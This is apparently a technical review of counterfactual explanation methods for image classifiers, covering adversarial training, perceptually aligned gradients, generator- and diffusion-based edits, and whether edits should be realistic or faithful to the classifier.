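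A linear classifier shows what happens to faint directions. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, consider labels *y* = ±1 and a score $w^\top x$. The worst L-infinity perturbation of size ε lowers the score for the correct label by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. If each weight has the same sign as its pixel's correlation with the label, the average score that remains is

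$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,w^\top x\,] - \varepsilon\|w\|_1 = \sum_i |w_i|\,\bigl(|\mathbb{E}[\,y\,x_i\,]| - \varepsilon\bigr).$$

A weight therefore raises this average only if its pixel's correlation with the label exceeds ε. Tsipras and colleagues trained two linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s, one normally and one adversarially with ε = 0.2. The normally trained classifier gave some weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Some of the weak correlations could be due to chance in a finite training set, so adversarial training may remove spurious patterns as well as predictive ones.

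Suppose adversarial training sets all the faint background weights in the earlier linear example to zero and leaves the stroke weights unchanged. Changing the background then no longer affects the score, so the smallest edit has to change the stroke, whichever distance the search uses. If the search uses L2, the length of the smallest edit also about doubles.

If the faint features predict the class, losing them can reduce accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for an artificial task with one strong feature, which matches the label 95 per cent of the time, and many faint ones. If there are 784 faint features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted by 0.14 towards the correct label, their average gives the correct label more than 99 per cent of the time. But an attacker who can move every feature by 0.29 can make that average favour the wrong label. Any classifier with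 99 per cent accuracy on this task has at most 19 per cent accuracy under this attack. A linear classifier trained adversarially relies only on the strong feature, so its accuracy is 95 per cent.

### From readable gradients to counterfactual edits

Tsipras and colleagues also found that the gradients of adversarially trained deep networks followed edges and other visible parts of the image, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise. They then ran attacks that allowed larger changes than in training. On MNIST, the L2 limit was 4, compared with 1.5 in training. The attacked images often looked like another class if the network was robust, but like noisy copies of the original if it was not. Tsipras and colleagues note that Ross and Doshi-Velez had already seen edited digits resemble their target class after penalising the size of a network's gradient.

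Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used this property to generate images in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). They started from random images with roughly the right colours for a class and adjusted the pixels to raise that class's score. The same procedure filled holes in photographs and turned horses into zebras. Their ImageNet classifier was only 45 per cent accurate, but the images made with it had recognisable features of many classes. Later work, such as *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), uses robust classifiers to steer image generators.

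In their horse and zebra experiments, some classifiers trained against L-infinity perturbations relied on the background instead of the animal, so the edits did not produce a meaningful change of species. Adversarial training discourages features that a small perturbation can reverse. A grassy background is not such a feature, and neither is a bright dot in the corner of every 4 if the permitted perturbations are too weak to erase it.

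Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, applied the idea directly to counterfactual explanations. Instead of looking for the smallest edit, they gave the search a fixed L2 budget ε and maximised the probability of the target class *t*:

$$x^{(t)} = \arg\max_{\|z-x\|_2 \le \varepsilon,\; z \in [0,1]^d} p_t(z)$$

With an ordinary network, the probability rose almost immediately and the picture gained only fine-grained noise. With robust networks, cats gained pointed ears and cars gained wheels. The method also worked on SVHN, a dataset of digits from photographs of house numbers, where features of the target digit appeared at an L2 distance of only 1.

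Augustin and colleagues obtained cleaner digits by adding a second kind of adversarial training, in which the network learned to give every class the same probability on unrelated images, even after an attack. Without this, adversarially trained networks could be very confident about images with no visible features of the predicted class. That may help explain why Theobald and colleagues still got many unconvincing digits from an adversarially trained network.

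The table shows accuracy on unaltered test images. The MNIST results come from Tsipras and colleagues and the others from Augustin and colleagues.

| Images | Perturbation size in training | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L-infinity 0.1 | 99.31% | 99.36% |
| MNIST | L-infinity 0.3 | 99.31% | 97.37% |
| MNIST | L2 1.5 | 99.31% | 99.24% |
| SVHN | L2 0.25 | 97.3% | 96.7% |
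| SVHN | L2 0.5 | 97.3% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 0.5 | 96.2% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | L2 0.5 | 81.5% | 70.6% |

Mild adversarial training costs little or nothing on digits. The cost is much higher for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs.

### Why robust gradients are readable

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain readable gradients by how a classifier responds to unrealistic changes. They assume that realistic images form a thin, curved surface in pixel space, called the data manifold. A small perturbation *u* then has two parts, one along the surface and one, $u_{\text{off}}$, at right angles to it. The gradient splits in the same way. For small random noise, the effect of each part on a score *f* depends only on the matching part of the gradient, so

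$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\bigl(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\bigr)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\bigl(f(x+u)-f(x)\bigr)^2} \approx \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}.$$

If the classifier hardly responds to noise that moves an image off the surface, the left side is small. The right side must then be small too, so the gradient points almost entirely along the surface, towards other realistic images.

Robust training methods do not distinguish between the two kinds of perturbation, so the reason for this effect is not obvious. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that the need for accuracy explains it. A classifier has to respond to some changes along the surface to tell the classes apart, but responding to changes that leave the surface does not make it more accurate. A penalty on the size of the gradient can therefore remove the second kind of response without reducing accuracy.

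Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this account. As they strengthened the robust training, sensitivity to changes off the surface fell first, while sensitivity to changes along it stayed about the same. Still stronger training also reduced sensitivity along the surface, and accuracy dropped steeply. To measure readability, they compared each gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, would change the image to make it more probable. The similarity was highest at an intermediate strength of robust training. So a classifier can be too robust to give readable edits, which agrees with Tramèr and colleagues' finding that some robust classifiers are insensitive to strokes that change a digit's identity.

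Srinivas and colleagues also added a letter A to MNIST images as a distractor. The ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training made this difference much larger.

The account does not fully explain the digit edits. Srinivas and colleagues do not rigorously prove that robust training makes a network ignore changes off the surface. Their theorem concerns small perturbations of one image, while an edit from 9 to 4 may take hundreds of steps. A gradient that points along the surface also need not point toward a 4, since real 9s vary in slant and thickness too.

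Another problem is that a feature can predict the class without being readable to people. Srinivas and colleagues prove that an ideal classifier's gradients contain only the part of the image that carries information about the class, and they hypothesize that gradients are readable exactly when they have this property. But a faint pattern that really predicts the class would belong to that part, so an ideal classifier could use it even if people could not see it. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the most accurate classifier does depend on faint features.

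Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse connection, whether training a classifier to have such gradients makes it robust. They trained networks on unaltered images but added a penalty whenever the gradient for a class pointed away from a chosen direction. That direction led from the training image to the average image of the class in one version, and came from a diffusion model in another. They then attacked each network on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 0.5 in L2 norm.

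| Training of a ResNet-18 | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial (L2) | 86.8% | 60.8% |

Networks trained only to have readable gradients became robust, though they lost more accuracy than networks given adversarial training. This also means developers can partly choose what a classifier's edits will look like. If training pushes every gradient for 4 towards an average 4, an edited 9 may resemble a 4 because of that training. The edit would still accurately reflect the finished classifier, but it would not be evidence that classifiers learn such strokes without being trained to.

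Ganz and colleagues judged readability by eye because they knew of no way to measure it. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey of adversarial robustness, notes that most claims about robust networks agreeing with human vision rest on visualisations. Srinivas and colleagues' comparison with a diffusion model gives a number, but it is between two machine-made pictures, and nobody was asked what they saw in them.

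### How much the digits improve

Senthilkumar (2024) measured the effect on MNIST in a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?* Senthilkumar trained four copies of a small network with one hidden layer of 128 units. One had ordinary training, and the other three were trained against L-infinity attacks of increasing strength. Senthilkumar then used a search to edit 100 test digits for each network, and repeated this five times with different digits.

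The search changed pixels directly, but unlike the plain pixel search, it combined a small distance penalty with a stronger penalty on images that were atypical of the target class by the network's own measure. Some searches stopped as soon as the target probability passed 0.5, just beyond the decision boundary. Others continued until the gradient almost vanished or they had taken 1,000 steps. To measure realism, Senthilkumar averaged the structural dissimilarity between each edit and the 100 most similar real images of the target class, so lower values mean more realistic edits.

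| Training perturbation | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Dissimilarity at the boundary | Dissimilarity past the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 0.2% | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| 0.05 | 98.3% | 6.2% | 0.416 | 0.262 |
| 0.1 | 98.4% | 29.8% | 0.411 | 0.236 |
| 0.3 | 96.9% | 65.3% | 0.412 | 0.221 |

For edits that continued past the decision boundary, the strongest adversarial training reduced dissimilarity by 43 per cent, and an edit from 3 to 8 looked far more like an 8. For edits that stopped at the boundary, the reduction was only 6 per cent. The 6 per cent figure is more relevant to counterfactual explanations, which are meant to be small edits. It is also hard to interpret, because an adversarial-looking 7 scored almost the same as a believable one on Altmeyer and colleagues' version of this measure.

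Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, give a possible reason for the poor results near the boundary. They studied the best-known adversarially trained MNIST network, which resisted L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. Its smallest adversarial examples still made little or no sense to people. Attacks that minimised L2 distance or the number of changed pixels fooled it with edits about as small as those that fooled an undefended network.

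They also found that rounding every pixel to black or white gave nearly as much protection against L-infinity attacks. Rounding returns a black pixel that has been raised to 0.3 to black, and most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white. A network could therefore become robust to these attacks by learning something like rounding, without relying any more on the shape of a digit. When large changes are allowed, the edits may look like digits even if the smallest edits do not.

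*Counterfactual Training*, also from TU Delft, uses the edits themselves as training material. During training, the method repeatedly does the following:

1. Choose some training images and give each a random target class *t*.
2. Search for an edit that the current network assigns to *t*.
3. Compare each successful edit $x'$ with a real image $x^+$ of class *t*, and add the difference between their target logits, $z_t(x') - z_t(x^+)$, to the training loss.
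4. Take a version of each edit from earlier in the search, when no pixel had changed by more than a set amount, and train the network to keep giving it the original label.

The third step lowers the network's score for an image edited into a 4 and raises its score for a real 4. The two effects balance out as the edited images come to resemble real 4s. The fourth step is a form of adversarial training that needs no separate attack.

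On MNIST, the average distance between the edits and real target images fell by 6 per cent compared with ordinary training. A second measure, which compares the two sets of images as a whole, got worse, but the change was far from statistically significant. Robustness improved greatly and accuracy on unaltered digits hardly changed. In the examples shown, edits of a 0 became recognisable as other digits. In a version that kept the top and bottom five rows of pixels fixed, the edits had to be 35 per cent larger, probably because the ordinary network could be fooled by small adversarial edits that the new network resisted.

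These gains are modest for a method that trains directly for realistic edits. They were much larger on some simple artificial datasets, where the average distance fell by up to 59 per cent.

### Classifying a digit by redrawing it

Schott and colleagues proposed a classifier that has to account for the whole picture. They trained a separate generator for each digit, ten in all. To classify an image, each generator searches for the internal code *z* that lets it redraw the image as closely as possible. Apart from a constant, the score for class *y* is

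$$\ell_y(x) = \max_z \Bigl[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|G_y(z) - x\|_2^2 - K(z)\Bigr],$$

where $G_y(z)$ is the redrawn image, σ sets how strictly it has to match, and *K* penalises unusual codes. The class with the highest score wins. If no generator can redraw the image well, a small constant added to every class makes the probabilities nearly equal, so the classifier is not confident about noise.

This formula predicts what a pixel search will do. Let $z_4$ and $z_9$ be the best codes for the current image. Differentiating the two scores with respect to the pixels gives

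$$\nabla_x\,(\ell_4 - \ell_9) = \frac{G_4(z_4) - G_9(z_9)}{\sigma^2}.$$

The gradient is the best available drawing of a 4 minus the best available drawing of a 9. If both drawings fit the rest of the image well, they differ mostly in the stroke that closes the loop. A plain pixel search on this classifier should therefore start by erasing that stroke, even without a realism penalty. Schott and colleagues report that most adversarial examples for their classifier moved strongly towards the point where people would be unsure which digit they saw.

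The classifier is slow because it tries 8,000 random codes per digit and then refines the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. Modelling images also doesn't guarantee good edits in a harder task. Augustin and colleagues tested JEM-0, a network trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs and to model what they look like. Its edits showed features of the target class but had many artefacts. It classified 40.5 per cent of attacked images correctly, compared with 70.4 per cent for an adversarially trained network.

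Golan and colleagues found that classifiers that model the distribution of images also predicted human judgements better than classifiers that only map images to labels. They asked people to judge images on which two classifiers disagreed, and no classifier predicted the answers fully. The experiment tested agreement with people more directly than a realism score does, but it did not test edits of real digits.

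### A readable edit of a different classifier

Suppose a faint speckle makes an ordinary network label a 9 as a 4, while an adversarially trained version changes its answer only when the loop opens. The open loop explains the second network's answer but does not show that the first network used the loop, because adversarial training is meant to change which patterns affect the answer and can also change how many features a network stores. An engineer who trains a robust copy of a network just to get readable edits may therefore be explaining the copy rather than the network in use.

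One reply is that both networks learn the same strokes, and adversarial training only removes the faint features that would otherwise dominate the edit. Some results support this. The ordinary network in Srinivas and colleagues' experiment responded more to the digit than to the added letter. Ilyas and colleagues removed most non-robust features from the training images, and ordinary training on those images still produced fairly accurate networks, so ordinary networks can learn robust features. But that experiment does not show how much they rely on robust features when faint ones are also available.

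Two classifiers can use the same feature but depend on it to different degrees. In Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, an ordinary linear classifier may give the strong feature some weight, but reversing that feature would leave its answer unchanged for at least 99 per cent of inputs. The adversarially trained classifier uses only the strong feature, so reversing it would always change the answer.

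Researchers could test whether digit networks behave like this by transferring strokes from the robust network's edits to the ordinary network's inputs. They would find an edit that changes a 9 to a 4 for the robust network, redraw its visible strokes smoothly to remove any faint pattern, and show the ordinary network the same 9 with those strokes applied. They would then compare the shift in the ordinary network's logits with the usual gap between real 9s and real 4s. If the strokes account for most of that gap on many images, and similar changes elsewhere on the digit do not, the ordinary network probably relies on those strokes too. If the strokes hardly move the logits, the reply fails for that network.

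Comparing different strengths of adversarial training would also help. If training only removes faint features, edits from more weakly trained networks should show the same strokes with more speckle around them. Senthilkumar's mildest adversarial training achieved about three quarters of the total improvement past the boundary, with no loss of accuracy. We would expect this if the strokes were already there, but the averages do not show whether the four networks drew the same strokes on the same digits.

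## Edits held to realistic images

Researchers can leave a classifier unchanged and allow only edits that produce realistic images, instead of retraining it to get readable edits. The realism then has to come from outside the classifier, usually from an image generator and sometimes from pieces of real images.

### Searching a generator's codes

A latent search uses an encoder, which turns an image into a short code, and a generator, which turns a code into an image. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, give one of the simplest versions:

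1. Encode the original image *x* to get a code *z*.
2. Generate the image *G*(*z*) and run the classifier on it.
3. If the target class has reached the chosen probability, stop and return the generated image.
4. Otherwise, move the code a small step in the direction that raises the target probability *f*, and go back to step 2.

The fourth step is ordinary gradient ascent, $z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z f(G(z))$, where η is the step size. Because there is no distance penalty, the edit stays close to the original only because the search starts from the original's code and stops as soon as it succeeds.

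For MNIST, Goldwasser and Hooker trained a variational autoencoder (VAE) with codes of 64 numbers. VAE training also spreads the codes out smoothly, so a code between those of two real digits usually produces a sensible digit. The classifier was a small convolutional network with 97 per cent accuracy. The search turned a 4 into a 9 by curling and lengthening its left prong, and a 0 into an 8 by squeezing the middle and adding a bar. It also corrected the network's label for a 6 that had been classified as a 0, by lengthening the stroke at the top left.

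The chain rule explains why these edits contain strokes instead of speckle. Let *J* be the matrix of rates at which each pixel changes with each number in the code. A small step then changes the image by about

$$\Delta x \approx \eta\, J J^\top \nabla_x f,$$

whereas a plain pixel search would change it by $\eta\,\nabla_x f$. The matrix *J* has 784 rows and 64 columns, so the code can move the image in at most 64 independent directions out of 784. If part of the classifier's gradient lies at right angles to all 64, it has no effect on the edit. Most speckle probably falls into that discarded part, because an autoencoder trained on clean digits has little reason to spend any of its 64 numbers on it.

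The factor $JJ^\top$ also distorts the directions that remain. Suppose one number in the code changes the slant of a digit and another opens the loop, and the first affects the pixels three times as strongly. If the classifier is equally sensitive to both changes, the step alters the slant nine times as much as the loop, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the classifier relied mainly on slant.

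Some of the digits' neatness also comes from how the autoencoder was trained. Goldwasser and Hooker penalised excess ink and rough edges during training, which encourages clean strokes regardless of the classifier. The search also starts from the generator's reconstruction rather than the original image. When they applied the method to photographs of celebrities, some reconstructions already differed from the original in profile, eyes or hair. Comparing the edited image with the reconstruction avoids attributing these differences to the classifier.

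### Steering and filtering with diffusion models

Simple VAEs tend to produce blurry photographs, so much of the recent work on photographs uses diffusion models. These networks learn to remove noise. Training mixes a clean image $x_0$ with random noise ε,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number *t* rises. The network learns to predict the noise. It can then make a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. If it starts from a partly noised photograph, the result keeps the layout of that photograph but may differ in detail.

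Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, used this process to edit ImageNet photographs:

1. Add noise to the original up to step 100 of 200.
2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the clean image, and run the classifier on the estimate.
3. Compute the direction that raises the target probability and the direction that increases the L1 distance from the original. Scale both to a fixed length.
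4. Remove a little noise, shifting the image along the first direction and against the second.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.

The diffusion model was trained on images without class labels, so everything specific to the target class had to come from the classifier. This partly reduces the concern that the explanation comes from the generator.

However, the edits were still adversarial with an ordinary classifier. One edit hardly changed a photograph of a ladybird, yet the network gave the result a 0.99 probability of being a weevil. A diffusion model alone does not prevent this, since it can reproduce an almost unaltered ladybird.

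Augustin and colleagues therefore brought in a second classifier, which had gone through adversarial training. Let *v* be the gradient of the classifier under study and *w* the gradient of the robust one. If the angle between them exceeds a limit α, the method moves along

$$u = \cos\alpha\,\frac{v}{\|v\|} + \sin\alpha\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|},$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of *w* at right angles to *v*. As long as α is below 90 degrees, a small enough step along *u* still raises the target probability.

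The second term contributes nothing to that rise at first, because a small step at right angles to a gradient leaves the score unchanged. If α is 30 degrees, a step of length 1 moves 0.87 along the classifier's own gradient and 0.5 along the borrowed direction. The classifier's own gradient had produced almost no visible change in the ladybird, so much of the visible change in the improved edits probably comes from the robust classifier. The original classifier may also respond to those features once they are visible, but testing this would require applying them separately. In a user study, people found the features in these edits more meaningful than those from two earlier methods, but the study did not test whether the classifier relied on them.

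Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, put the diffusion model in front of the classifier as a filter. The filter $F_\tau$ adds a little noise to an image and then removes it, which also removes most fine speckle. An ordinary attack, projected gradient descent, then minimises

$$L\bigl(F_\tau(x'),\,y'\bigr) + \lambda\,d(x',x).$$

The attack adjusts the pixels of *x′*, but the classifier receives only the filtered version, so speckle that the filter removes cannot help the attack reach the target class *y′*. For faces, Jeanneret and colleagues used 5 of 50 noise steps and ran the attack for 50 steps.

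The filter can change parts of the picture unrelated to the classifier's answer. Jeanneret and colleagues mention that it may alter a person's hairstyle when the attack targets the smile. In a second stage, they mark the areas that changed most, restore the original everywhere else and let the diffusion model blend the two. This protects the hair if it lies outside the marked area, but within that area it cannot separate changes due to the diffusion model from changes due to the classifier.

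On photographs of celebrities, Jeanneret and colleagues' method usually gave more realistic edits than their earlier one. When the aim was to change whether a face was smiling, it altered an average of 2.94 facial attributes, compared with 3.72 for the earlier method. It did slightly worse for age, altering 3.20 compared with 3.13. They describe the filter as making a fragile classifier robust without changing its weights. An edit found this way explains the classifier and filter together, so it cannot show a faint pattern that the filter removes, even if the classifier relies on that pattern in normal use.

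More recent methods rely even more on the generator. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text descriptions. To turn a dog into a cat, the method first changes "an image of a dog at the beach" to "an image of a cat at the beach" and redraws the photograph to match. It then adjusts the picture to raise the classifier's confidence and limit unnecessary changes. The method does not need a robust classifier, but the cat is in the picture before the classifier has any influence on it.

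*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds a layer of named concepts, such as "smiling" and "young", into the diffusion model. A user changes one concept from 0 to 1, and the model denoises the image to match the new value. An external classifier's gradient marks the region that may change, and the method pulls the rest of the image back to the original. The concept layer therefore determines what appears in the region that the classifier helps select.

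Oueslati and colleagues compared their method with a version of *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* that works on compressed images. For smiles, their method reduced the average pixel change from 0.0227 to 0.0156. It reached the target for 97.9 per cent of faces, compared with 99.8 per cent for the older method. Realism improved only slightly, from 11.65 to 11.42 on a version of the Fréchet distance. The edits have become smaller and cleaner, but it is harder to tell how much of their content comes from the classifier.

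### Copying parts of real images

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) avoids generators by copying regions from real images. The method starts with an image and a second image that the network assigns to the target class. It then searches for the fewest regions of the second image that would change the network's classification if they replaced regions of the first.

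The replacement happens inside the network. On MNIST, the last convolutional layer of their network represented each digit as a grid of 4 by 4 cells, with 20 numbers in each cell. If *h*(*x*) is the grid for the original and *h*(*t*) the grid for the target image, the mixed grid is

$$h^* = (1-a)\circ h(x) + a\circ P\,h(t).$$

The vector *a* has a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep, and ∘ multiplies each whole cell by its entry in *a*. The matrix *P* rearranges the target's cells, so a stroke can move to a different place. The search tries all 256 pairs of cells, makes the replacement that most increases the probability of the target class, and repeats until the classifier predicts that class.

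The search needed an average of 2.67 replacements on a network with 98.4 per cent accuracy. In one example where the target was a 4, the best first replacement added the 4's left-hand stroke to an empty part of the original digit. Turning a 3 into a 5 took several replacements, including one that replaced the upper curve with a horizontal stroke.

Goyal and colleagues illustrate the results by pasting the matching regions together as pixels. But the network gave the changed answer for the mixed grid rather than the pasted picture, and there may be no image that the network would represent by that grid. It would be easy to run the network on the pasted picture and check whether the answer changes there too.

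A cell copied from a real 4 contains both the visible stroke and any faint pattern that real 4s have in that region. This is an advantage if the aim is to keep everything the network uses, because copying does not filter out non-robust features the way a generator might. But anyone looking at the pasted digit will naturally attribute the classifier's response to the stroke alone.

The explanations depend more on the pair of classes than on the particular photograph the edit copies from. On photographs of 200 bird species, the search picked the same location in the original image 78 per cent of the time when given different target images of the same species, compared with 42 per cent when the target species differed.

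*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* takes pixel values from real scans instead of regions. To see what would make a classifier detect a tumour in a scan it considers healthy, the method works as follows:

1. For each training scan classified as showing a tumour, find a minimal set of pixels that still produces that answer when a blank value covers all the others.
2. Find the tumour scan closest to the healthy one, and list the brightness values in its minimal set.
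3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy scan, at the position of that set.
4. Move the pixels in the rectangle gradually towards the listed values, running the classifier after each change.
5. If the answer does not change, try a larger rectangle. If it does, smooth the edges and return the image.

One version also requires that removing the minimal set from the tumour scan changes the classifier's answer. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* reports that, within fairly strict limits on the size of the edit, this version changed the answer for 85 per cent of 560 brain scans and 67 per cent of 277 photographs of skin lesions. A GAN and a diffusion model also changed many answers, but usually with much larger edits, and the GAN's results were very similar to one another.

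Every brightness value in such an edit comes from a scan the classifier labelled as a tumour, but the method does not preserve how the values were arranged. The filled rectangle therefore need not look like a tumour, and the classifier may be responding to an unusual patch. The paper accepts this, and treats a harmless-looking change that makes the classifier report disease as the kind of fault an audit should find.

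### What the generator contributes

The main objection to generator-based edits is that their realism may reflect the generator instead of the classifier. In *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem (2023) tried to turn a 9 into a 4. They ran the same latent search on the same digit and simple network with two different VAEs. With the stronger VAE, the top of the 9 disappeared and left a convincing 4, but with the weaker one, the search failed to produce an image that the network labelled a 4.

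The network had learned the same things in both cases, but a reader might have concluded from the first result alone that it had learned well what a 4 looks like, or from the second alone that it kept 4s and 9s well apart. Altmeyer and colleagues recommend using latent search with care.

This single example does not prove that the convincing 4 is misleading. The network labeled it a 4, so removing the top of the digit, together with whatever else the generator changed, was enough to produce that label. The picture cannot show whether the network also relies on something the generator cannot draw.

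The earlier linear classifier, with its faint background weights, is an example of this. If a generator can change only the stroke, a latent search produces an edit that looks like a proper repair to the digit and correctly shows that the classifier uses the stroke. But no search with this generator could reveal that the classifier also uses the background, which supplied 76 per cent of the effect of the smallest unrestricted edit.

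A generator's edits also reflect its own training data. Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power*, audited six classifiers by searching the outputs of GANs. For each original image, a genetic algorithm produced edits with different trade-offs between plausibility, size of change and effect on the classifier. The GAN supplied both the images and the standard of plausibility. For digits, they trained the GAN and the classifier on separate parts of MNIST. An incomplete digit, such as a 9 with a break in its loop, can count as plausible because the GAN's training images included similar ones, regardless of what the classifier learned from its own.

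Del Ser and colleagues' audit of a footwear classifier shows how easily the effects of the classifier and the GAN can be confused. For a man's shoe, all the edits they show kept the shape and changed the colour. They conclude that the classifier is very sensitive to colour, citing the average brightness of its training images as support. They also conclude that shape matters so much to the task that the search had to preserve it. But the GAN had learned to turn outlines into pictures of shoes, so it may have been unable to change the outline much.

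Oueslati and colleagues provide the clearest case of how training data limits which edits can appear. They tried to add beards to photographs of women, a combination that is rare in their training set. The older diffusion method changed the classifier's answer to "beard" for 74.8 per cent of the photographs, though the added hair often looked pasted on. Their own method did so for 1.3 per cent and mostly left the faces unchanged. They count this as a success because the edits respect the correlations in the data, but it fails as an explanation of the classifier. The older method shows that the classifier would often recognise a beard on a woman, while the newer one shows only that such photographs are rare.

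### Realism according to the classifier

In their paper comparing three ways of turning a 9 into a 7, Altmeyer and colleagues try to get realistic edits from the classifier itself. They call an edit realistic if it could have come from $p(x \mid y)$, the distribution of real images of the target class, and faithful if it could have come from $p_\theta(x \mid y)$, the distribution implied by the classifier's weights θ. The two distributions agree only if the classifier has learned what the target class looks like.

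An ordinary classifier does not output a distribution over images, so they have to construct one. They define the energy of an image as the negative of its target logit, $E_\theta(x \mid y) = -z_y(x)$, and treat images with low energy as probable. To draw samples, they start from random pixels and repeatedly take a small step that lowers the energy, adding fresh noise *r* each time:

$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\nabla_x E_\theta(x_j \mid y) + \epsilon\, r_j.$$

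The samples for 4 should look like 4s if the network has learned the digit's shape, but they may look like noise if the network is fragile. An edit's unfaithfulness is its average distance from these samples, just as the realism measure is its average distance from real images of the class.

Their search method, ECCCo, minimises

$$L(x', y) + \lambda_1\,d(x', x) + \lambda_2\,E_\theta(x' \mid y) + \lambda_3\,\Omega(x').$$

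The first two terms are the usual loss and distance. The third favours images for which the classifier gives a high target logit. The last term, Ω, penalises uncertainty. It uses conformal prediction, which checks a classifier's scores against held-out data and gives each image a set of possible labels. A strange digit may get several labels where a clear one gets only one, so the penalty steers the search away from strange images. A variant called ECCCo+ also restricts the search to the main directions in which the training images vary, which is a milder constraint than an image generator.

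The table shows their MNIST results for a simple network and a convolutional one. Lower is better throughout.

| Method | Unfaithfulness, simple | Distance to real images, simple | Unfaithfulness, convolutional | Distance to real images, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 0.243 | 0.420 | 0.248 | 0.387 |
| ECCCo+ | 0.246 | 0.306 | 0.248 | 0.310 |
| Latent search | 0.248 | 0.301 | 0.248 | 0.301 |
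| Schut and colleagues | 0.247 | 0.303 | 0.250 | 0.289 |
| Plain pixel search | 0.247 | 0.344 | 0.249 | 0.335 |

ECCCo's edits were the most faithful on the simple network, but the best and worst methods differed by only 2 per cent. Its edits were also the least realistic on both networks. Altmeyer and colleagues show a better example of ECCCo turning a 3 into a believable 5 while keeping the useful parts of the original. However, the averages give little support to the idea that faithful digit edits look good when the network is better.

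The results on tables of data are much clearer. A test on California house prices compared a group of ordinary networks with a group of joint energy models, which learn both to classify records and to model what real records look like.

| Method | Unfaithfulness, ordinary | Distance to real data, ordinary | Unfaithfulness, joint energy | Distance to real data, joint energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
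| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Latent search | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Plain search | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

ECCCo's edits were far more realistic for the models that had learned what the data look like. The latent search's edits were about equally realistic whether or not the models had learned this, scoring 0.58 and 0.59, and on MNIST they scored 0.301 for both networks. Their realism barely depended on the classifier, as one would expect if it came from the generator. This is better evidence for the objection than the pair of 4s, because it covers many edits.

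The faithfulness measure favours ECCCo, because ECCCo searches for images with a high target logit and the samples that define faithfulness also have high target logits. The measure also relies on the implied distribution, which is partly arbitrary for an ordinary classifier. Adding the same amount to all ten logits of an image leaves its class probabilities unchanged, and the amount can differ from image to image. Two networks can therefore assign identical probabilities to every image and still imply different distributions. Training a joint energy model constrains these amounts, unlike ordinary training, by raising the logits of real data relative to those of generated data.

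### Whether an edit has to be realistic

Supporters of a realism constraint reasonably object to unrestricted edits. Jeanneret and colleagues argue that if an edit adds something unlike anything in the training data, nobody can tell whether the classifier responded to the added object or to the strangeness of the whole image. Oueslati and colleagues go further, arguing that adversarial edits don't show which features would have to change.

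Realistic images can also expose faults that people can recognise and check. Augustin and colleagues used DiG-IN to generate images on which two classifiers disagreed as much as possible. One of them, which compares photographs with the text of class names, labelled plain waffles as "waffle iron" and stone bridges as "steel arch bridge". Unlike an imperceptible pixel edit, these images showed the researchers which real photographs to look for. They found photographs of waffles and stone bridges, and the classifier made the same mistakes on them.

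The opposing view is that a realistic edit is not necessarily informative. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* argues that the most useful image for an audit is one that stays close to the original and that the classifier accepts as the target class, whether or not it looks realistic. *ECCCos from the Black Box*, an earlier version of the paper by Altmeyer and colleagues, warns that focusing narrowly on plausible edits may make a highly vulnerable classifier appear to have learned sensible representations. Realistic edits can also be hard to interpret. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations through Region Constraint* (2025) shows a photograph of a jay that an earlier method had turned into a bulbul, another bird. The result is realistic and close to the original, but so much changed at once that it is almost impossible to tell why the classifier's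 answer changed. The paper proposes restricting edits to a chosen region.

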